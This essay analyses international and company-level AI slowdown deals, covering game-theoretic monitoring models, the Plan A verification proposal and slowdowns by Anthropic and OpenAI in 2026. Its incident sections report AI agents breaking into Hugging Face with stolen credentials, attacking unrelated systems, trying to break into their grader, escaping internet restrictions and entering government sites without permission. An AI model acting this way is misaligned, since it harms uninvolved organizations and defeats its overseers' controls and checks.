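The game uses the payoffs from the table of racing and slowing at the start. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Gan adds inspectors who would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month. Each country pays 27*m* for them in advance.

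If the inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Over a window of *w* months, the chance that they find nothing is e^(−*mw*), so a country has no reason to cheat if

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

A cheater gains 0.7 if it escapes discovery and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so the chance of escape can be as high as 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, before cheating pays off. Inspectors can therefore deter a breakout with only a 32 percent chance of catching it. Taking logarithms shows that *mw* must be at least 0.383.

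At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the inspectors need to make 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The inspections reduce each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still comfortably more than it would get by racing.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the deal, so the monitoring rate *m* can't go above 0.0556. At that rate, the inspectors deter a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the actual window is shorter, the countries could still buy enough monitoring to prevent cheating, but it would cost more than the deal is worth.

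Deterring a breakout is much easier than making sure that one would fail. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter one, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formula, lowering that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what each country gains from the deal. A deal with minimum monitoring therefore relies on both governments judging their chances correctly, and a government that overrated its ability to hide a project might cheat anyway. Inspectors also can't guarantee that the deal starts. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country does better by racing if it expects the other to break the deal.

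### Whether the other side would really restart

The inspectors deter cheating only if the cheated country would act on what they find. In the example, it gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it would restart. But which option is better depends on how dangerous the resumed race would be.

The game's risks, between 10 and 40 percent, are lower than those in Gan's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. By then the response window has begun to shrink, and the deal works only until month 10.4.

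Lower danger instead makes countries less willing to pay for monitoring. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, each country would certainly restart, but avoiding the race is worth less to them, so they would pay for enough monitoring only during the first few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 5.3 months. In this model, a deal is easiest to keep when both governments fear the race, but not so much that they would give up control to avoid it.

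### Why time runs out

During a joint pause, neither country improves its models, so the capability gap stays the same, but both keep building data centres. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train the leading models has grown at about that rate for a decade. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A country that breaks the pause after a year therefore starts from the same capability, but with four times the computing power and twice the research speed.

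| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls more slowly than research speed rises, because much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't depend on its chips. Catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring leaves each country with less than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so they no longer have a deal both would accept.

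In Powell's account of war, bargaining breaks down because power is about to shift. Here the visible gap stays the same, so a government that watched only test scores would think the deal was stable even as it had less and less time to respond to a breakout.

Inspectors who are quick enough at first may therefore be too slow later. If they take ten months to discover a breakout, they will catch one that begins on the first day of the pause in time, but will be about six weeks too late for one that begins a year in. The leader also needs time to restart its research, and if that takes two months, it can rely on the deal only until month 10.9. The US government faced a similar question when it prepared for the START nuclear treaty. A 1989 assessment that Gan cites distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time.

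If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the deal would hold only until month 10.9. A deal that also limited the building of new data centres should last longer, since growth in computing power is the only thing in the model that makes the deal end sooner.

These dates depend on assumptions Gan chose and are not forecasts. The assumptions include the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the leader's own response window, which stays at 12 months, and the definition of a successful breakout as drawing level with the paused leader. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because in the simulation the leader still finishes first after a 36-month stop. The dates therefore apply to a world where even a temporary advantage is dangerous.

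### How a lead helps a deal and how it hurts

A lead makes a deal easier to keep because a follower has to close the gap before a breakout pays off. How much time this gives depends on what the follower can do by itself. All the followers in this table start six months behind:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
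| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 months | Never |
| None, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the first. By Gan's formula, a deal with a follower that copies nothing and has as many chips as the leader could begin only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half as many chips as the leader, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter as many.

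The leading American companies are much closer together than that. A company three months ahead of an equally equipped rival has a window of about 2.6 months, so a deal between them could start only if monitoring cost less than two fifths of what Gan assumes. That may be possible within one country, where a regulator can send inspectors without negotiating for access.

If two countries are exactly level, a breakout puts the cheater ahead on the first day, and no monitoring is fast enough. Gan therefore also considers breakouts that succeed only once the cheater has a large advantage. The deal holds until month 12.4 if the cheater needs an advantage equal to a year of full-speed development at the pace at the start of the scenario, but it never works if six months' worth is enough.

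But a leader that is likely to win the race also makes the deal less attractive to the follower. In the main example, each country expects half the control of the technology, both in a race and under the deal. Suppose the leader instead expects 55 percent. The follower, expecting 45 percent, then gets 0.6 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.88 in a race and 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.32 under the deal. An unanswered breakout still brings it 3.2. The follower therefore gains 1.44 by choosing the deal over a race, instead of 1.5, and a breakout that escapes discovery would add 0.88 instead of 0.7.

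The follower is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors. The critical window rises to 8.9 months, and the deal holds until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If the leader expects 60 percent, the deal lasts 2.9 months.

A longer lead would probably give more time to respond but also make the follower less satisfied. Gan doesn't connect these effects, so the model can't show which would be stronger. The leader can make the follower more satisfied, though, by offering it better terms than it would get from a race. If the follower expects 45 percent of the control in a race but would get half under the deal, the last workable month moves back to about 18 under the same equations. The leader's payoff before monitoring costs falls from 2.68 to 2.5, still far above the 1.12 it expects from racing. A leader that wants a long deal therefore has reason to keep its lead but demand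 less than the lead would allow.

### Making a deal last longer

Because the cost of monitoring limits what both countries will accept, cheaper monitoring has a large effect:

| Change to the deal | Critical window | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
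| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |

The 31.8 months is the maximum this game can produce, because after that point less of the planned 36-month pause remains than a cheater would need to catch up, and the leader restarts on schedule before a breakout can succeed. Halving the cost also makes a deal possible with the equally equipped follower, whose catch-up time is 4.4 months. By Gan's formula, that deal would hold for about five months.

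The last row requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and to let inspectors check that it does. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the deal's value to each country from 2.5 to 2.6. That small difference adds six and a half months to the deal, because a country gains less by breaking out and each side will pay more to keep the deal going. Gan calculates that the extra term is worthwhile if checking it raises monitoring costs by less than 27 percent.

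### Models that stay inside the company

Inspectors looking for a breakout have to see what a developer has built as well as what it has released. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version of their model where a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time. The rival can't see the capability until the firm deploys it, and it earns no money and creates no danger before then.

A firm can use this lag to race in secret. When the rival notices, it starts racing too, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which brings more profit until a disaster happens.

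How much this matters depends on the hazard. When the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag is. When it is high, pacing can hold at any lag, because neither firm wants to pass the safety threshold even if its rival can't see it. Between these levels, pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh give an equation for the longest lag that pacing can survive. With the profit values used earlier and a hazard that stays constant past the threshold, it gives these results:

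| Hazard past the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

One unit of time is how long a firm takes to gain one unit of capability at full speed, so these numbers don't convert into months. They show that firms in more danger can tolerate slower discovery. A short enough lag still doesn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

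Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from promising to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Their model probably understates how much such disclosure matters. Real companies use unreleased AI models to write code and do research, so a hidden model can help its developer pull further ahead, and it can cause harm before any customer has used it.

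### Two effects of knowing about a rival

This seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, where teams usually take the least care when they know each other's capabilities. Both results can be right, because the teams can do different things with what they know.

In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't adjust its caution to what the other does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed. If one firm sees a breakout early, it can respond before the other has gained much, so both have less reason to cheat. Information therefore makes the continuing race safer, because each firm can see whether the other has kept its word, even though it makes the one-time race more dangerous by showing teams how close it is.

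If two developers have no agreement, announcing that they are about equally advanced could make both hurry. Once they have agreed to slow down, secrecy becomes the larger danger. This suggests agreeing on a slowdown, or at least on how to respond if one developer races ahead, before disclosing their progress to each other.

A deal could also let each country confirm that the other had paused without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind the other was. Without publishing how good each side's best model is, inspectors can count chips and check that nobody has started a large training run. Released models would still reveal much about the gap.

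Inspection also carries a security risk that Gan's game leaves out. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a military data centre is idle might also learn how to attack it. If governments count such risks in the price of monitoring, that price could be well above the 27 in the example.

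### The terms of Plan A

Plan A is one of the most detailed proposals for a joint slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems.

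The two countries make the deal in 2029. They then let AI improve under a shared ceiling on capability, which both raise at the same rate. In 2035 they pause with systems about as capable as the best human experts, use them to work on alignment, and resume in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how each country would check on the other. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places under their influence. Inspectors at the factories would make sure every new chip went to a licensed buyer.

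The governments would then track down the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. Finally, the chips would go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could monitor how the other's chips were used. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

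*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if countries let them in. A more technical alternative would be to fit the chips with devices that report their location. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and setting up test sites for the hardware.

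The plan also includes a harsher punishment for cheating than a return to racing. If one country broke the deal, the other could sabotage or destroy its data centres, which the plan's supporters call mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects this to be one of the few parts that most people remember. Gan doesn't model this punishment, but the game shows why it might help. If a cheater that got caught received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall from 6.9 to 4.4 months and the deal would hold until about month 30.

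### Whether Plan A could last five years

Plan A's pause is three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but a cheater would probably catch up more slowly under Plan A's terms. In Gan's example the cheater secretly runs its whole normal research programme, while under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. By the catch-up formula, a follower that normally needs 12 months to catch up would need about two years with 1.5 percent of its chips. The cheater's hidden stock also couldn't grow much while inspectors controlled the factories, so the window would shrink more slowly.

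The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the difference may be because gaining a decisive advantage takes longer than catching up with a paused leader.

Computing power would still matter if a country cheated openly. It could expel the inspectors and put every chip in its licensed data centres to work. Its rival would know at once, but would have less time to react than when the agreement was signed, because both countries would have far more chips after years of construction. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to deter this kind of breakout in particular. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that nobody knows how fast a cheater could gain a decisive advantage or, therefore, how fast the other side would have to strike.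 The threat also has to be believable, and a government might hesitate to bomb or sabotage data centres if it feared starting a war.

Politics could end the deal before technology does. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them, and that the last one expired in 2026. He says the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore thinks the two countries should try to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

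### Other objections to Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front. These terms are the most likely to win over Beijing, but also the most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing.

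Gan's results make this harder to resolve. If China catches up during the deal, each country has less time to respond to a breakout, so the deal needs better monitoring just as the United States is losing its protection against cheating. If China stays well behind, it has more to gain by cheating. Plan A's strict control of chips is a reasonable answer to the first problem. To address the second, the United States would have to offer China a share of the benefits that doesn't depend on its position in the race.

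A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement also worries that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to build a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Counting chips would then reveal little. The critic wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, while Plan A requires much of that research to be public.

One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments knew of such a method, since each could then run dangerous systems without the other noticing. Keeping research secret from the public wouldn't solve that problem.

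Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms and relies on additional chips for much of its progress. Another participant in the discussion suggests heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve instead, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. In Gan's model, slower growth in computing power would keep the response window open longer. But every improvement in algorithms would reduce the number of chips a cheater has to hide.

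The plan leaves much of the regulation open. In reply to a critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors conceded that it sets little structure beyond open research and the threat to destroy computing power, and otherwise expects countries to handle problems case by case. Such open terms make the plan easier to sign, but Gan's game assumes that both sides agree on what a breakout is. Two governments that had never settled which experiments count as capability research could accuse each other of cheating and restart the race without either intending to.

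## What leading developers have promised and done

Anthropic has written the idea of spending a lead into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company handles the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. The policy was first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with one that depends on what other companies do.

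### A promise to pause while ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic has such an argument, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

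A model is highly capable if it could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, where the bar is a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached that bar. METR started from a later baseline and looked only at well-specified tasks, and Tech Trenches gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

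The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei believes, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no one else will soon build a comparable model. So the clause about being in the lead probably didn't require any of Anthropic's slowdowns in 2026.

Anthropic made two other promises about competitors. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic makes no promise to pause in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the prisoner's dilemma described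 at the start.

Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. As a small check on its own use of this argument, it requires the board and a separate trust, as well as the chief executive, to approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

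Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned all along that it might drop important commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that its commitments were binding. He also came to think that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

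Some readers didn't accept that the earlier promise had been so loose. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer will delay "if needed" until its safeguards are ready. The reader thought it would be strange to read into this an unspoken exception for when competitors don't delay too.

Both sides have a point, since a company that can rewrite a promise hasn't bound itself, but people had still made plans around the promise. Since the change, a rival that is catching up knows that Anthropic will end a pause when the rival gets close. The rival can't use the pause to get far ahead, which makes pausing safer for Anthropic, but everyone else gets no more safety from the pause than Anthropic's lead allows. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4, in force from July 2026,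 still has an appendix on competitors.

In November 2026, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quoted Amodei as saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't mention competitors. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. The promise is weak if the company isn't willing to look for evidence against its belief.

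### Six slowdowns

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of their work at least six times:

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | Four months | Fear of misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its agents' attack on another company |
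| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by 30 November | Agents that got around their restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorized behaviour and researchers' concerns |
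| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

Four of the six came after AI agents had done things that nobody had asked them to do.

### Pauses that followed incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The New Indian Express, METR's investigation found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The leader's system in the opening example had the same kind of fault, but it had not attacked anyone else.

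OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and concluded that Claude had broken into three organizations. A month later, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

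OpenAI's September pause was broader. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company stopped both training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes some of the incidents that preceded the pause. One agent on a training task found a gap in its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot and caused users' images to leak. Agents also got into government websites without permission. OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised concerns.

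OpenAI presents its September pause as a voluntary sacrifice. No regulator ordered it, and two months without training could use up most of a lead of a few months. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers would have reason to stop them anyway, because it could be sued and customers won't want the same agents working on their own systems.

These pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that hasn't yet become apparent. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, partly because its staff were worried about what the model might do.

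### Time given up by choice

Anthropic had planned to release its Mythos model widely in February 2026 but held it back until June. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to build protections before more people could use the model for cyberattacks. He was also concerned about developers training their own models on Mythos's answers, and was more worried that those models would pick up its dangerous abilities without its safeguards than about losing business to them.

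Amodei estimates that Anthropic gave up much of its lead through the delay, but it did so only in the market, since it could use Mythos itself throughout. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorized group also got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November came earlier in development. Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns by predicting text, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wanted better protection for the new model's weights and better alignment, and that he ruled out any safety or security incident, or a credible fear of one, as the cause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. General releases of new frontier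 models are also on hold until the company gets better at spotting misuse.

Anthropic is using the time partly to move more than 100 people, some of them senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of other technical staff to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. It is also cleaning up its training environments and data, and checking major new algorithms before using them to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

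This is close to what follows from the earlier sections, with one possible exception. Amodei's figures are about people, but much of the benefit of a pause in Gan's illustrative scenario comes from giving safety research the chips that capability research had been using.

Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic probably lost less of its lead than that, because it kept doing other research and selling its models. But every later stage of training has to wait for pretraining, so the next model will probably arrive at least six weeks late.

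Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can know even this much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that the schedule did change in some way.

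The prospectus doesn't show how much of the delay came from concern for safety. A training run can also be late because the chips or the data aren't ready, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. It is also unclear how far Anthropic chose the delay and how far incidents prompted it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted in September to incidents at Anthropic like those at OpenAI, though less serious, and blamed them partly on poor filtering of broken training environments. Anthropic is now repairing the same kind of environment during the delay, which Amodei says no incident caused. That can be true, but the earlier incidents must have made the delay easier to justify inside the company.

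### Restraint that costs little

Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to let people study a model before it influences the next one. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

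If Anthropic finished a frontier model every seven weeks, about the time between its releases of 22 September and 9 November, researchers would have to work without the newest model nearly a third of the time. They could still use the previous one, which would be only a few weeks older, so they would lose little speed. The direct benefit would also be small, judging by Gan's scenario, in which even a nine-month lag helps only a little.

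The better argument for waiting is that the developer might catch a fault like the one in the opening example. A model that tampers with its grader might do more harm if it helped train its successor. Two weeks could be enough to notice the tampering, though probably not to find out why it happened.

Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company appears to check the 14 days or to log which jobs used the new model. This could be fixed fairly easily, because Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work in its offices, and one of them could read such a log.

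### What the rivals did

Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

If so, Google has taken first place in one kind of work. Anthropic's training delay can't have caused this, because no model from a run planned for November could have been on sale by the 18th. Any loss of position for Anthropic will show only when its next model would have come out, probably during 2027. Neon wasn't a response to Amodei's essay either, since the essay appeared 12 days later. At most, Neon shows that a competitor was strong enough for six weeks to matter.

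OpenAI's September pause didn't lead its rivals to hold back products either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Those models must have been well advanced before the pause, so the releases are weak evidence of how rivals would have responded with more notice. Anthropic first disclosed its decision to delay pretraining about a month after OpenAI's pause, but neither company has said that one slowdown encouraged the other.

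According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders describe the September pause as the kind of decision the company has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's slowdown can end a race because its rival sees it and can slow down too. If two companies slow down in the same autumn but neither can see what the other has stopped, each accepts the disadvantages of restraint without gaining much assurance about the other.

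### A pledge that a rival matched

The clearest case of one company copying another began on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to its employees', so they could check its training and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

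Anthropic's only immediate commitment concerned the evaluators. Infobae calls this a serious measure but objected that it let others watch Anthropic without slowing it down, and that any real slowdown always depended on someone else. The objection was fair in September, but the pretraining delay has since addressed part of it.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded within days. He agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development, and Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that he called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal.

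This fits Amodei's "Race to the Top" better than anything else in 2026. But OpenAI matched the least demanding part of the plan, which takes hardly any time away from development. Even that part has proved hard to carry out. Zvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, to protect their trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

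Pressure also came from staff, including the employees' petition that Axios described. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the industry wasn't taking the danger seriously enough. According to Reporter.gr, other employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly warned of catastrophic risks. A petition doesn't commit any company to anything, but these companies compete for a small number of researchers. If the same opinion is common at all of them, a chief executive who slows down has less reason to fear losing people to a faster rival.

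### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. They also want every developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want common standards to keep careful developers from falling behind. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and ask other leading developers to commit to the same.

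OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using *perplexity* together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. The first threshold would be about whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve.

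A shared measure would be useful, because two companies can't agree to stop at the same point unless they can tell when each has reached it. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI published its progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

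The statement suggests that OpenAI is willing to slow down with others, but it doesn't yet amount to matching Anthropic's delay. OpenAI gives no dates, puts no numbers on the thresholds, and doesn't say who would enforce them. Its leaders could reasonably answer that they had already paused in September, before Anthropic's delay was public. An agreed measure of what each company had stopped would make it possible to check that answer.

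### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Many critics see these calls for restraint as a way to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams will let those laboratories write the regulations and then shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's broader argument, made decades ago, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

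The timing has also made people suspicious. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, though it concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress is better evidence for the critics. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and the department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The bill would also have overridden some state safety laws. After it leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the part about state laws. In his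 November essay, Amodei asks for an agency with much wider powers to block models, and wants states to be free to go further.

The charge of self-protection fits the draft better than the essay. A weak national law that cancels stricter state laws would suit a large company very well. A long wait before using new models would hurt the leading companies most, because their newest models are the most useful for research. But tests, audits and resident evaluators cost small and large companies roughly the same, so they would be a greater burden for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

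Even if the rules did keep newcomers out, they might still make a catastrophe less likely, since a race with fewer teams is usually safer in the *Racing to the precipice* model. But customers would have less choice, and a few companies would have more power. OpenAI defends competition in its statement because it helps to stop any one organization from gaining too much power. The critics mostly address whether Anthropic would profit from a law, which is a separate question from whether the law would make people safer.

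### Whether slowing down helps China

The American government objected mainly because of China. President Trump said in September that no slowdown was needed and that one would endanger America's lead. He said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If Bessent is right, enmity is close to 1, where the race model predicts the least caution.

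The objection is weak when applied to what the companies have done. When Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, the American lead hardly changes, because OpenAI and Google keep working and are at most a few months behind Anthropic, if they are behind at all. Chinese developers gain on the United States only if the best American models as a group arrive later. Even if every American company had lost the same six weeks, that would have been about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average.

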